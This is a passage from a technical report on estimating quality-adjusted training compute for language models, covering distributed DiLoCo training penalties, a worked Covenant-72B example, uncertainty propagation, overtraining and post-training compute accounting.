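Its other assumption, that each eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, fails in newer experiments. Belilovsky and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model with AdamW, H = 30 and up to 96 replicas. With 64 replicas, its loss was 2.881. Their 178-million-parameter data-parallel model reached almost the same loss, 2.880, with about an eighth of the compute. So η was about 0.12, and the 64-replica run needed more than eight times the compute of a centralised one. Under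 Epoch AI's rule, 64 nodes would need only 1.5² = 2.25 times as much. The ordinary DiLoCo runs of Horoi and colleagues give a similar η of 0.14 for 64 replicas, but this is weak confirmation because the two studies share several authors.

At eight replicas, the two studies give η values of 0.66 and 0.69, close to the 0.70 from Charles and colleagues for a similar model, so the disagreement with Epoch AI's rule comes from how the penalty grows beyond eight replicas.

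Small batches explain part of this growth. Both studies kept the total batch fixed, at about 2 million tokens for the 512-million-parameter model, so each of 64 replicas had only about 33,000 tokens per step. The best batch size increases with model size, and Charles and colleagues found that it also increases with the number of replicas. A much larger model could therefore use a total batch large enough for 64 replicas, and its penalty would probably be smaller, but with 10,000 replicas each one's batch would again be too small.

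### Why η can exceed 1

In the table of η values, one-replica DiLoCo beats data-parallel training at every size. It saves no communication, since a single replica has no other to exchange updates with. The only difference is the outer optimiser, which applies momentum to the net change in the weights every 30 steps, and this improves training slightly. With two replicas, the improvement outweighs the loss from merging once models reach 2.4 billion parameters.

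Rahman restricts η to values between 0 and 1, which would turn an estimate of 1.03 into 1. This keeps the factor a discount, but the measured η still combines the loss from communicating less with the gain from a different optimiser. A run with four replicas may have an η of 0.95 because it lost 5% by communicating less, or because it lost 12% that way and gained 8% from the optimiser.

The benefit can be much larger than 8%. Horoi and colleagues propose IsoLoCo, which changes the outer step so that a few dominant directions in the averaged update no longer outweigh the rest. At 512 million parameters, IsoLoCo with one replica reached a loss of 2.589, compared with 2.633 for data-parallel AdamW, which corresponds to an η of about 1.5. With 16 replicas, IsoLoCo was still slightly better than data-parallel training, and with 64 replicas η was 0.48. Measured against IsoLoCo with one replica,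 η for 64 replicas is 0.34, which is the better estimate of how much adding replicas reduces efficiency.

The inner optimiser matters even more. Belilovsky and colleagues compared several at 512 million parameters. The table converts each optimiser's losses into η using that optimiser's own two data-parallel runs, so that its general quality cancels out.

| Inner optimiser | Data-parallel loss | η, 8 replicas | η, 32 replicas | η, 64 replicas | η, 96 replicas |
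|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPlus | 2.610 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Muon | 2.586 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| AdamW | 2.646 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

These values are rough because they come from a curve through two points, and the last value for AdamW lies outside the curve's range. Even so, with 64 replicas, η varies sixfold between optimisers at the same model size, number of tokens and merge interval. Belilovsky and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the replicas' updates. SPlus and SOAP spread this noise more evenly over all directions, so averaging the updates leaves less error in the worst direction.

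The choice of reference matters just as much. The SPlus run with 64 replicas ended at a loss of 2.646, the same as data-parallel AdamW. Its η is therefore 1.00 with AdamW as the reference, 0.72 with SPlus and 0.49 with SOAP. To isolate the effect of limited communication, the centralised run should use the same inner and outer optimisers as the distributed one, and the benefit of a better optimiser should be counted in effective compute. For the DiLoCo runs of Charles and colleagues, that means using the one-replica loss as the baseline, which lowers η at 2.4 billion parameters from 0.80 to 0.74 for eight replicas and from 1.03 to 0.95 for two.

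Tuning can distort η in the same way. *DistP* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) trained DiLoCo models with 823 million parameters, four replicas and about 21 tokens per parameter. The baseline took its learning rate from a formula that Charles and colleagues had fitted in another setup. Tuning a model with 29 million parameters instead, and using rules to adjust its settings for the larger one, lowered the validation loss by 8.1% with the same number of replicas and the same amount of communication.

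On the loss curve of Charles and colleagues, the 8.1% difference corresponds to about six times the compute. That curve may not fit the DistP models exactly, but the difference is clearly larger than any penalty Charles and colleagues measured for using eight replicas. DistP includes no data-parallel run, so it provides no value of η, but it does show that a low η may reflect a badly chosen learning rate.

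### Whether equal loss means equal ability

Converting loss into compute assumes that a distributed model and a centralised model with the same loss are equally capable. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, present evidence against this. They used nanochat, a compact program that covers every stage of building a chatbot, to train three versions of a model with about 550 million parameters. One used data-parallel training throughout, another used DiLoCo with eight replicas throughout, and a hybrid used DiLoCo for pretraining and data-parallel training for the later stages. The table gives their scores after the final stage.

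| Benchmark | Data-parallel | DiLoCo | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 33.0% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 43.6% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.4% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

Acker and colleagues describe DiLoCo's pretraining loss as competitive. Because the hybrid also failed to recover, they conclude that infrequent merging damages the model's internal representations in a way later training can't repair.

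Acker and colleagues' own loss figures don't support that conclusion. They report a pretraining loss gap of 0.15 to 0.20, while Charles and colleagues found only 0.045 for a model of this size with eight replicas. Losses on different text are not strictly comparable, but on the curve of Charles and colleagues, a gap of 0.15 to 0.20 would mean an η between 0.2 and 0.3. The DiLoCo model was already much weaker before fine-tuning began. Its merge interval was longer, at 100 steps, and Acker and colleagues took their settings from earlier studies instead of tuning them for nanochat.

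The benchmarks also exaggerate the difference. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and even the data-parallel model scored only 8 points above that. A somewhat weaker model can easily score no better than chance. On HumanEval, the data-parallel and DiLoCo versions differ by only two of 164 problems.

A fairer test would be to stop a data-parallel run early, when it reaches the same loss as the DiLoCo model, and fine-tune both models the same way. Acker and colleagues didn't do this, so their results fit either explanation.

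Other results suggest that models with lower loss are also more capable. Charles and colleagues tested their models on three benchmarks, and one-replica DiLoCo, which had lower loss than data-parallel training, also had higher accuracy in nearly all settings. In the experiments of Jovanović and colleagues, the 8.1% reduction in loss came with a rise in mean accuracy over five benchmarks from 41.1% to 45.2%. But none of these models went through fine-tuning, where Acker and colleagues saw the largest differences. Converting loss into compute therefore seems reasonable for base models, but there is no good test of it yet for fine-tuned models.

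### Estimates for large runs

Covenant-72B is the largest published run of this kind. Rahman reports that it compressed updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and bases the η_comp of 0.99 on this result. Methods of this type store what the compression left out and add it to the next update, which helps explain why the loss is so small.

Rahman also reports that Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B with far fewer training tokens. This comparison is little help in estimating η, because much of the improvement probably came from three more years of progress in data and training methods. Dividing Llama 2 70B's training compute (about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP) by Covenant-72B's (4.8 × 10²³ FLOP) would give an η of 1.75. Measuring the effect of limited communication alone would require a centralised run with the same text and settings, which would mean paying in full to train a second 72-billion-parameter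 model.

Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) changes the merge so that it goes ahead once enough replicas have reported and gives more weight to those that processed more tokens. According to Rahman, it can mix different types of chip in one run without making the model worse. That is encouraging for η, but it doesn't establish the loss relative to a centralised run.

For anything larger, η is an extrapolation. Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many replicas. He describes these extrapolations as mostly pessimistic. The newer experiments with AdamW suggest they could also be too optimistic, since the penalty grew faster than expected beyond eight replicas and stopped shrinking between 2.4 and 10 billion parameters. Better optimisers reduce the penalty. The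 studies with 64 or more replicas used models of at most 512 million parameters, and the 10-billion-parameter model was trained with at most four replicas, so the combination of model size and replica count that matters for a frontier-scale run is untested.

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters is trained with 64 replicas. Epoch AI's rule gives an η of 0.44, while results from the small AdamW models imply 0.12 and those from the small SPlus models imply 0.72. The estimate of η is therefore uncertain by a factor of six. Knowing the optimiser would narrow this range considerably, and a comparison with data-parallel training, even at a tenth of the model's size, would narrow it further.

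## Combining the factors and stating the uncertainty

The open model Covenant-72B is a good case for the full calculation because its developers published its size, its training length and most of the settings that affect η. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how up to 20 participants each trained a replica on their own machines and merged the replicas over the internet every 30 steps.

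### Covenant-72B from start to finish

The model has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so its raw training compute, estimated as 6ND, is 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Its context was only 2,048 tokens, so attention adds about 2%.

The training records allow a rough check on D. Each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, an average of 16.9 participants contributed to each merge, and the run had 6,190 rounds of 30 steps. Multiplying these gives 1.23 trillion tokens, 12% more than the reported total, possibly because some participants completed fewer than 30 steps in a round.

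On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates for each merge, and the system selected 16.9 of them. 6ND excludes the compute used for rejected updates, consistent with the rule on discarded branches. A count based on all participants' chip-hours would include that compute and be about 44% higher. An analyst who starts from that count has to lower η to match, or the rejected work will be counted as useful.

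**Allocation.** With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues:

1. The size penalty is 482.01 / (7.27 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 = 0.0804.
2. The data penalty is 2,085.43 / (1.1 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 0.0821.
3. The reducible loss R is 0.1625.
4. An optimal run reaches this R with 4.78 × 10²³ FLOP, so χ = 4.78 / 4.80, or 1.00 to two decimals.

The C4 law, the recommended second choice, puts the optimum at about 39 tokens per parameter for this budget. Covenant-72B was trained on 15, which gives a χ of about 0.92. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their FineWeb law to filtered web pages, which also made up most of Covenant-72B's training text. That law gives a χ of 0.62, but only because it puts the optimum at an implausible 1.4 tokens per parameter. A reasonable range for χ is 0.92 to 1.00, so nearly all of the discount comes from η.

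**Communication.** The replicas used the SparseLoCo optimiser. At each merge, a replica sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in its update (1.56%), rounded to two bits each, and carries most of the remainder over to its next update. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with data-parallel training on small models. The table shows the paper's results with 16 replicas. The last column converts the losses into η by interpolating between the paper's data-parallel models with 178 million, 512 million and 2 billion parameters.

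| Parameters | Steps between merges | Values sent | Loss | Data-parallel loss | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 million | 15 | 1.56% | 2.76 | 2.69 | 0.50 |
| 512 million | 50 | 1.56% | 2.92 | 2.69 | 0.11 |
| 512 million | 50 | 12.5% | 2.80 | 2.69 | 0.34 |
| 2 billion | 50 | 6.25% | 2.36 | 2.34 | 0.85 |

Covenant-72B merged every 30 steps and sent 1.56% of the values, which puts it between the first two rows. Those two rows alone would suggest an η between 0.11 and 0.50.

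The second row is probably too pessimistic for a long run, though. The 512-million-parameter models trained for about 2,400 steps and merged every 50, which allowed at most 49 merges. Each replica sent 1.56% of the values per merge, so over the whole run it sent fewer values than the model has parameters. With 6,190 merges, a replica of Covenant-72B that took part throughout would have sent almost 100 values per parameter. How much compression harms training therefore depends on the number of merges, and a single figure such as the 0.99 in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* can't hold for every run.

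The 2-billion-parameter result is more encouraging, although it comes from a less compressed run. Because both losses are rounded to two decimals, the true η could be anywhere from about 0.78 to 0.92. But rounding can't explain the improvement over the smaller model, which had an η of about 0.28 with the same interval, compression and number of replicas.

In *LACCO* (2026), going from 8 to 16 replicas raised the loss of a 134-million-parameter DiLoCo model from 3.029 to 3.143. On the loss curve of Charles and colleagues, that increase is equivalent to losing more than half of the remaining compute, whereas Epoch AI's rule of thumb implies losing about 13% for each doubling. The experiment kept the other settings fixed, so better tuning might have reduced the increase.

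*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) challenges the finding that larger models tolerate longer intervals. Merging every 1,000 steps hardly hurt a model with 160 million parameters but clearly hurt those with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model trained on Wikipedia text and the 600-million-parameter model on FineWeb, so the training data may explain part of the difference. The 1,000-step interval is also much longer than the 30 steps used for Covenant-72B.

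A plausible range for η is 0.5 to 0.9. The lower end is the small-model result with the same compression but half the interval, and is close to the 0.58 that Epoch AI's rule gives for 17 replicas. The upper end allows for a little improvement over the 2-billion-parameter model. This range is a judgement, not a statistical interval. It extrapolates to a model 37 times larger, and values below 0.5 are possible. Late in the run, the loss levelled off until the team reduced the outer optimiser's step size, which suggests that the settings were not ideal.

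The midpoint of 0.5 and 0.9 on a logarithmic scale is 0.67. Using this midpoint and the refit's χ of 1.00, Covenant-72B has a quality-adjusted compute of 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Estimating η from benchmark scores would give a much higher value. LLM360 K2, a centrally trained model with 65 billion parameters, used 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its average over the seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues report is almost the same as Covenant-72B's (69.3% and 69.6%), so dividing K2's compute by Covenant-72B's would give an η of 1.14. As with Llama 2 70B, differences in the training text make this estimate unreliable. For example, a final phase on higher-quality text, with only 1.3% of the tokens, raised Covenant-72B's MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1%.

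### Whether the factors multiply

Multiplying χ by η assumes that limited communication reduces effective compute by the same fraction regardless of the run's ratio of training tokens to parameters. This assumption can noticeably change the result for a heavily overtrained model.

The earlier run with 160 billion parameters and 28.2 trillion tokens used 2.7 × 10²⁵ raw FLOP. If η is 0.5, one approach is to calculate χ from the full run and multiply it by η. Another is to treat the communication loss as wasted tokens and halve D before applying the scaling law.

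| | Multiply by η | Remove tokens first |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the scaling law | 28.2 trillion | 14.1 trillion |
| Size penalty | 0.0611 | 0.0611 |
| Data penalty | 0.0251 | 0.0323 |
| Reducible loss R | 0.0862 | 0.0934 |
| Optimal compute for this R | 1.68 × 10²⁵ | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |
| Quality-adjusted compute | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |

The second result is 27% higher because a run with fewer useful tokens is less overtrained. Halving the tokens lowers the ratio from 176 to 88 tokens per parameter and raises χ from 0.62 to 0.79. The run already used more text than was efficient, so losing half of it matters less than losing half the compute of a well-proportioned run.

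The two figures fall on opposite sides of 10²⁵ FLOP, so whether this run exceeds a limit set at that level depends on the order of two steps, even if N, D and η are known exactly.

The difference is reversed for an undertrained model, because it has too little training text for its size. With GPT-3's proportions, halving the tokens would leave 36% of the quality-adjusted compute, compared with 50% under multiplication. Covenant-72B is close to the optimum, so the two methods differ by only 3% for an η of 0.67.

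Each method is exact under a particular assumption about how communication affects loss. Multiplying the factors is right if rare merging raises the reducible loss, R, by the same percentage at every ratio of tokens to parameters. An η of 0.5 then corresponds to a 13% rise in R. If rare merging instead makes a fixed share of the tokens useless, the analyst should remove those tokens first. In the 160-billion-parameter run, losing them raises R by only 8%.

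Charles and colleagues found nearly parallel loss curves for overtrained models, which is consistent with a constant percentage penalty, but the curves would look almost the same if the penalty took the form of wasted tokens. For a 550-million-parameter model with four replicas and 16 times the usual tokens, the refit implies a gap in total loss of about 0.6% with a constant percentage penalty and 0.3% with wasted tokens. That difference is hard to see on a plot that also shows the much larger effects of model size and training length.

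Charles and colleagues also tested formulas for predicting loss from model size and the number of replicas on the 2.4-billion-parameter models. A formula that adds a separate penalty for replicas had an average error of 0.0043. One that multiplies the reducible loss by a replica factor did somewhat better, at 0.0035. The best formula, with an error of 0.0025, let the number of replicas change how quickly loss falls with model size, which means the penalty isn't a constant percentage across model sizes. All of these models had 20 tokens per parameter, so the comparison provides little evidence about overtraining.

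Multiplying the factors is good enough near the optimum. For a heavily overtrained or undertrained distributed run, a report should give both figures until someone tests this with more replicas and publishes the losses.

### Measuring the loss and inverting once

There is a way to avoid the question entirely. If the final loss L of the distributed model is known, an analyst can put it straight into the earlier inversion formula:

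$$C_{\text{quality}} = 6\left(\frac{K}{L-E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

Chudnovsky and colleagues did the same for repeated data. The measured loss already includes the effects of a poor ratio of tokens to parameters, infrequent merging, and any interaction between them, so the factors don't need to be multiplied. The values of η in the SparseLoCo table come from this kind of comparison. Those models had about 20 tokens per parameter, so χ was close to 1 and the whole gap could be attributed to η.

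The calculation needs two things:

- **A common test set and tokeniser.** A tokeniser with longer tokens makes each one harder to predict. Covenant-72B's tokeniser has a vocabulary of 262,208, compared with 32,000 for the models in the SparseLoCo experiments, so their losses are not comparable. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text, instead of tokens, removes most of this problem.
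- **A reference curve on the same data.** K, γ and E have to come from centralised, compute-optimal runs with the same text and otherwise the same training recipe.

The curve also has to be precise. For a model with Covenant-72B's predicted reducible loss of 0.16, an error of 0.01 in L or E changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 1.4. The same error matters less for smaller models, whose reducible loss is larger. If two reference runs have losses on either side of the measured loss, the analyst can interpolate between them and doesn't need E.

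Anyone with enough hardware can measure Covenant-72B's loss, because the developers released the model's checkpoints. The reference curve is harder to get, though it needs only smaller runs. Four runs, each with three times the compute of the last and the largest with 1% of Covenant-72B's, would together use about 1.5% of the original's compute, plus the compute for tuning. Each would have to end with the same phase of training on higher-quality text as Covenant-72B. The remaining weakness would be that the curve has to be extrapolated to 100 times the compute of the largest reference run.

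Separate factors are still needed for a planned run, which has no final loss yet, and for a closed model whose developer publishes neither its loss nor its weights. They also help to find the cause of a poor result, because a single inversion gives only the total discount and can't separate the effects of bad proportions, infrequent merging, repeated text and a badly chosen learning rate.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

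Because the factors multiply, their errors combine most simply as logarithms. Take the natural logarithm of each range's upper end divided by its lower end, and halve it. If the errors are independent, the combined half-width is the square root of the sum of the squares:

$$w = \sqrt{w_C^2 + w_\chi^2 + w_\eta^2}$$

The next table does this for Covenant-72B, starting with the case where only a rough compute estimate is available. The error in that case is a factor of 1.4, the typical disagreement between the two counting methods.

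| Source of error | Range | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 1.4 times too high or low | 0.34 |
| χ | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.04 |
| η | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Combined, if independent | 1.57 times too high or low | 0.45 |

The logarithmic midpoints of χ and η are 0.96 and 0.67, which give a central estimate of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing and multiplying it by 1.57 gives an interval of 2.0 to 4.8 × 10²³. Adding the half-widths directly would give 1.6 to 6.0 × 10²³, but this assumes that all the errors are in the same direction and at their limits.

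N and D are published, so assuming a 1.4-fold counting error is too pessimistic. Replacing it with the 12% discrepancy in the token count narrows the interval to 2.2 to 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. η then accounts for about 86% of the combined variance, so better estimates of χ or raw compute would barely narrow the interval further.

This interval has no exact probability because the range for η is a judgement, the range for χ is the distance between two fitted laws, and 1.4 is an average disagreement. To get a 90% interval, an analyst first has to convert each of the three ranges to a 90% range.

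#### Errors that factors share

The square-root formula fails when one mistake affects several factors. The most common example is an error in the number of tokens, D, which affects both raw compute, C, and χ. If the parameter count, N, is correct but D is wrong by a factor of 1.4, the quality-adjusted figure is wrong by a factor of about 1.4 for Covenant-72B, 1.2 for the overtrained 160-billion-parameter run and 1.6 for undertrained GPT-3. The safest method is to vary D and repeat the whole calculation, instead of giving C and χ separate errors.

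A second shared error comes from converting loss into compute. If the scaling law makes loss fall too slowly with compute, it overstates the compute needed to close every loss gap, so both χ and η come out too low. Suppose a distributed run had Llama 3 8B's range for χ, 0.18 to 0.29, and Covenant-72B's range for η. The product of χ and η would be uncertain by a factor of 1.46 if their errors were independent, and by a factor of 1.70 if the errors always moved together.

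Shared errors can also cancel. An analyst might measure the final loss, invert it to get the total discount, and then divide by χ to find η. If χ is too low, η comes out too high by the same factor, and their product is unaffected. Treating the two errors as independent would make the product's uncertainty interval too wide.

### A template for reporting

A reader can check or update a quality-adjusted figure only if its inputs are reported with it. The table lists the minimum to report, using Covenant-72B as an example.

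| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw compute | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP from 6ND, excluding rejected updates |
| N and D | 72.7 billion parameters, including embeddings; about 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Scaling law | Refit: A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43, β = 0.3658; second law: C4 |
| χ | 1.00 under the refit, 0.92 under the C4 law; no correction for repeated text |
| η | 0.67, range 0.5 to 0.9; extrapolated from SparseLoCo runs with 16 replicas and up to 2 billion parameters |
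| Reference recipe | Centralised, compute-optimal training with AdamW |
| Method | Factors multiplied; removing tokens first gives about 3% less |
| Quality-adjusted compute | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, range 2.2 to 4.2 × 10²³, treating errors as independent |

If a measured loss and a suitable reference curve are available, they replace the entries for χ, η and method. The report should then name the test set, the tokeniser and the reference runs. The entry for η will usually become outdated first. One data-parallel comparison at 7 billion parameters, with the same text, replica count and merge interval, would be better evidence than everything the current range is based on.

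## Comparing runs trained in different ways

Two runs with equal quality-adjusted compute should reach about the same loss if both developers used similar text and methods. Many interesting comparisons don't meet that condition. One model may have been trained on another model's output, had a fifth of its training compute used for reinforcement learning, or come out two years later. The resulting error ranges from a few per cent to a factor of several hundred.

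### Overtraining to save on running costs

A model takes about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes in use, so a smaller model costs less to run. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save compute overall by training a small model for longer. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* treats this as a minimisation problem. For a target loss ℓ and D_inf tokens of expected use over the model's lifetime, the developer looks for the N and D that minimise total compute:

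$$\min_{N,D}\; 6ND + 2ND_{\text{inf}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(N,D) = \ell$$

The answer has no practical closed formula, so the paper computes it numerically. The developer also has to forecast demand before training begins.

Take a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. According to the paper, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.1 times as much text would reach the same loss and save 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the lifetime total. This calculation uses the 2022 constants. Under the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the saving is 28%:

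| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 260 billion | 576 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.0 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²² |
| Compute for 2 trillion tokens of use | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Lifetime compute | 7.2 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |
| χ | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The smaller model's χ of 0.84 discounts its training compute by 16%, but the extra 0.4 × 10²² FLOP of training saves 2.4 × 10²² FLOP in use. The lowest lifetime compute for this loss is about 5.1 × 10²² FLOP, with a model of roughly 6 billion parameters. If that design were the reference instead of the compute-optimal one, the 7-billion-parameter model would get a factor of 0.98 and the 13-billion-parameter model 0.71, so their order would reverse.

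Rahman accepts in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that some overtraining is desirable, although χ lowers the adjusted figure for any amount of it. The smaller model still has the same loss as an optimal run with 2.0 × 10²² FLOP, whatever the developer's reason for choosing its size. The adjusted figure is therefore suitable for comparing the quality of models, and is misleading only if readers treat it as a measure of wasted compute.

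The saving grows with demand. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, the paper recommends 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the text, which saves 28% even under the 2022 constants. Prices can favor even smaller models trained on more text, because an operation often costs more in use than in training. In an example from *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?*, by Sardana, Portes and Doubov, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model with 2 trillion tokens of use is within 1% of the lowest lifetime compute but costs 36% more than the cheapest design.

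*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* adds another reason to prefer small models: they can make more attempts at a problem for the same compute. On a budget of 140 billion operations per token, a 70-billion-parameter model can make one attempt and an 8-billion-parameter model almost nine. The paper fitted scaling laws to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. On average over eight tasks, the best design was a heavily overtrained model. This measure of success suits tasks where users can easily check answers, as in much programming, but extra attempts are of little use if nobody can tell which one is right.

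Developers have moved in the direction these calculations suggest, towards more tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 1 65B on about 20 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 70B on over 200. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that the ratio of model size to compute-optimal size falls to 0.58 times its previous value each year. With training compute fixed, that would nearly triple the ratio of tokens to parameters each year. If a developer started at the optimum and followed this trend for two years, its training runs would then have a χ of about 0.66. But the estimate uses the active parameters of mixture-of-experts models, and comparing these with the optimum for dense models exaggerates how overtrained the models are.

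#### What an economic model assumes

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, treat N and D as business decisions. In their analysis, a monopoly firm pays for 6ND operations to train a model and 2N for each token it sells, and a better model attracts more demand. They assume that parameters and data are perfect complements, so quality depends only on whichever is in shorter supply. Under this assumption, overtraining is never profitable, because the extra text raises costs without improving quality.

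Under this assumption, a run at ten times the best ratio would have a χ of 0.1, compared with 0.63 under the refit. The assumption is therefore unsuitable for judging overtraining, although it simplifies the mathematics. The model is more informative about total spending. In it, profitable training compute can grow by at most 7.6-fold a year if the price buyers will pay rises in proportion to quality, and by at most 4.1-fold if it rises with the logarithm of quality. Hao and Merrill put actual growth at fivefold a year, which is profitable only under some of their more optimistic demand curves.

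#### Very high ratios

χ is less certain for extreme overtraining. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* reports on 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest was trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end. The paper takes this as evidence against a critical size below which a model can't match a larger one. But the refit implies such a size and still predicts that a 150-million-parameter model's loss falls by another 0.1 between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The experiment is consistent with both views.

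The paper also found that formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimate the benefit of more training text. The refit relies on runs of that kind, so its χ may be too high for a heavily overtrained model. Refitting on the paper's own longer runs doesn't give a better value. The resulting constants give Llama 3 8B a χ of about 0.11, but they also imply an optimum of fewer than two tokens per parameter at that model's compute budget, which is implausible.

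### Fine-tuning an overtrained model

χ describes a model at the end of pretraining, while users mostly meet models after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned intermediate versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, versions with more pretraining were always better. Afterwards, the version with 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the version with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. Its performance was similar to that of a version with only 1.5 trillion.

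Under the refit, quality-adjusted compute rises 24% over the second half of pretraining, from 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP at 1.5 trillion tokens to 2.5 × 10²¹ at 3 trillion. That gain disappears in fine-tuning, but the adjusted figure is still much closer to the fine-tuning result than raw compute, which doubles.

The intermediate versions came from one training run and had different learning rates, which might have caused the effect. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, each until its learning rate reached zero. Models with longer pretraining still lost more of their ability when random noise of a fixed size was added to their parameters. They also lost more when fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. Longer pretraining therefore seems to make a model more fragile, and at some point this outweighs the improvement from the extra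 training.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to the falling learning rate in pretraining. As the rate falls, the model settles where the loss rises more steeply in some directions, so later changes to its parameters do more damage. They fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models and found that, at the same fine-tuning loss, a lower fine-tuning learning rate preserved more of the model's general ability.

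*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that fine-tuning does less damage when the training signal shifts gradually from pretraining text to instructions, or when some pretraining text stays in the mix. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* finds that overtrained models are still preferable after supervised fine-tuning, even though they are harder to fine-tune.

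The damage depends so much on the fine-tuning method that a fixed correction to χ would make little sense. In these experiments, it also appears only at very high ratios of tokens to parameters. OLMo-1B showed it at about 3,000 tokens per parameter, while 7-billion-parameter OLMo models showed no decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Llama 3 8B, with 1,875, is in the untested range between them. For moderately overtrained models, equal adjusted compute is still a reasonable guide to how good they will be after similar fine-tuning.

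### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL is now a standard part of *post-training*, everything developers do to a model after pretraining. The Chinchilla formula predicts the loss on held-out text, which RL isn't designed to reduce, so the formula can't describe what RL achieves.

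The usual measure in RL is the share of problems the model solves. This can't exceed 100%, so researchers need a curve that levels off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped one:

$$P(C) = P_0 + \frac{P_{\max} - P_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

P₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, P_max is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the RL compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s were 1, for example, reaching 90% of the gain would take nine times as much compute as reaching half of it. More RL compute can't take the model past P_max, which depends on the base model and the RL method. An analyst could define an RL version of χ from such a curve, but it would hold only for one base model and one set of problems.

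#### The share of compute

Few developers publish how they divide compute between training phases. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1% of pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, they cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total, a higher share than they say they would have expected a year earlier. This is only one model, and the share at other developers could be much lower or higher.

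Even counting operations is harder for RL than for pretraining, because the model generates its own training text. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N. If the developer keeps one answer in four, each token in the kept answers takes 14N operations in total. Generation requires far more operations when it involves search. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, used 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose a move in self-play and about 10¹¹ to train on it, so more than 99% of its operations went into generating examples. Erben and colleagues would count all of these operations, because the examples depended on the model's state when they were generated.

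#### Why the two totals don't add up

Suppose a developer gave Llama 3 8B an RL phase with a quarter of its pretraining compute, or 20% of the new total. An analyst who knew only N and total compute would infer 18.75 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion. Under the refit, that would raise the adjusted figure by 7%, from 1.31 to 1.40 × 10²³ FLOP. The increase is small because the model is already so overtrained that more text adds little to the adjusted figure. But the RL phase would have added no ordinary text, so the 7% would not measure its effect.

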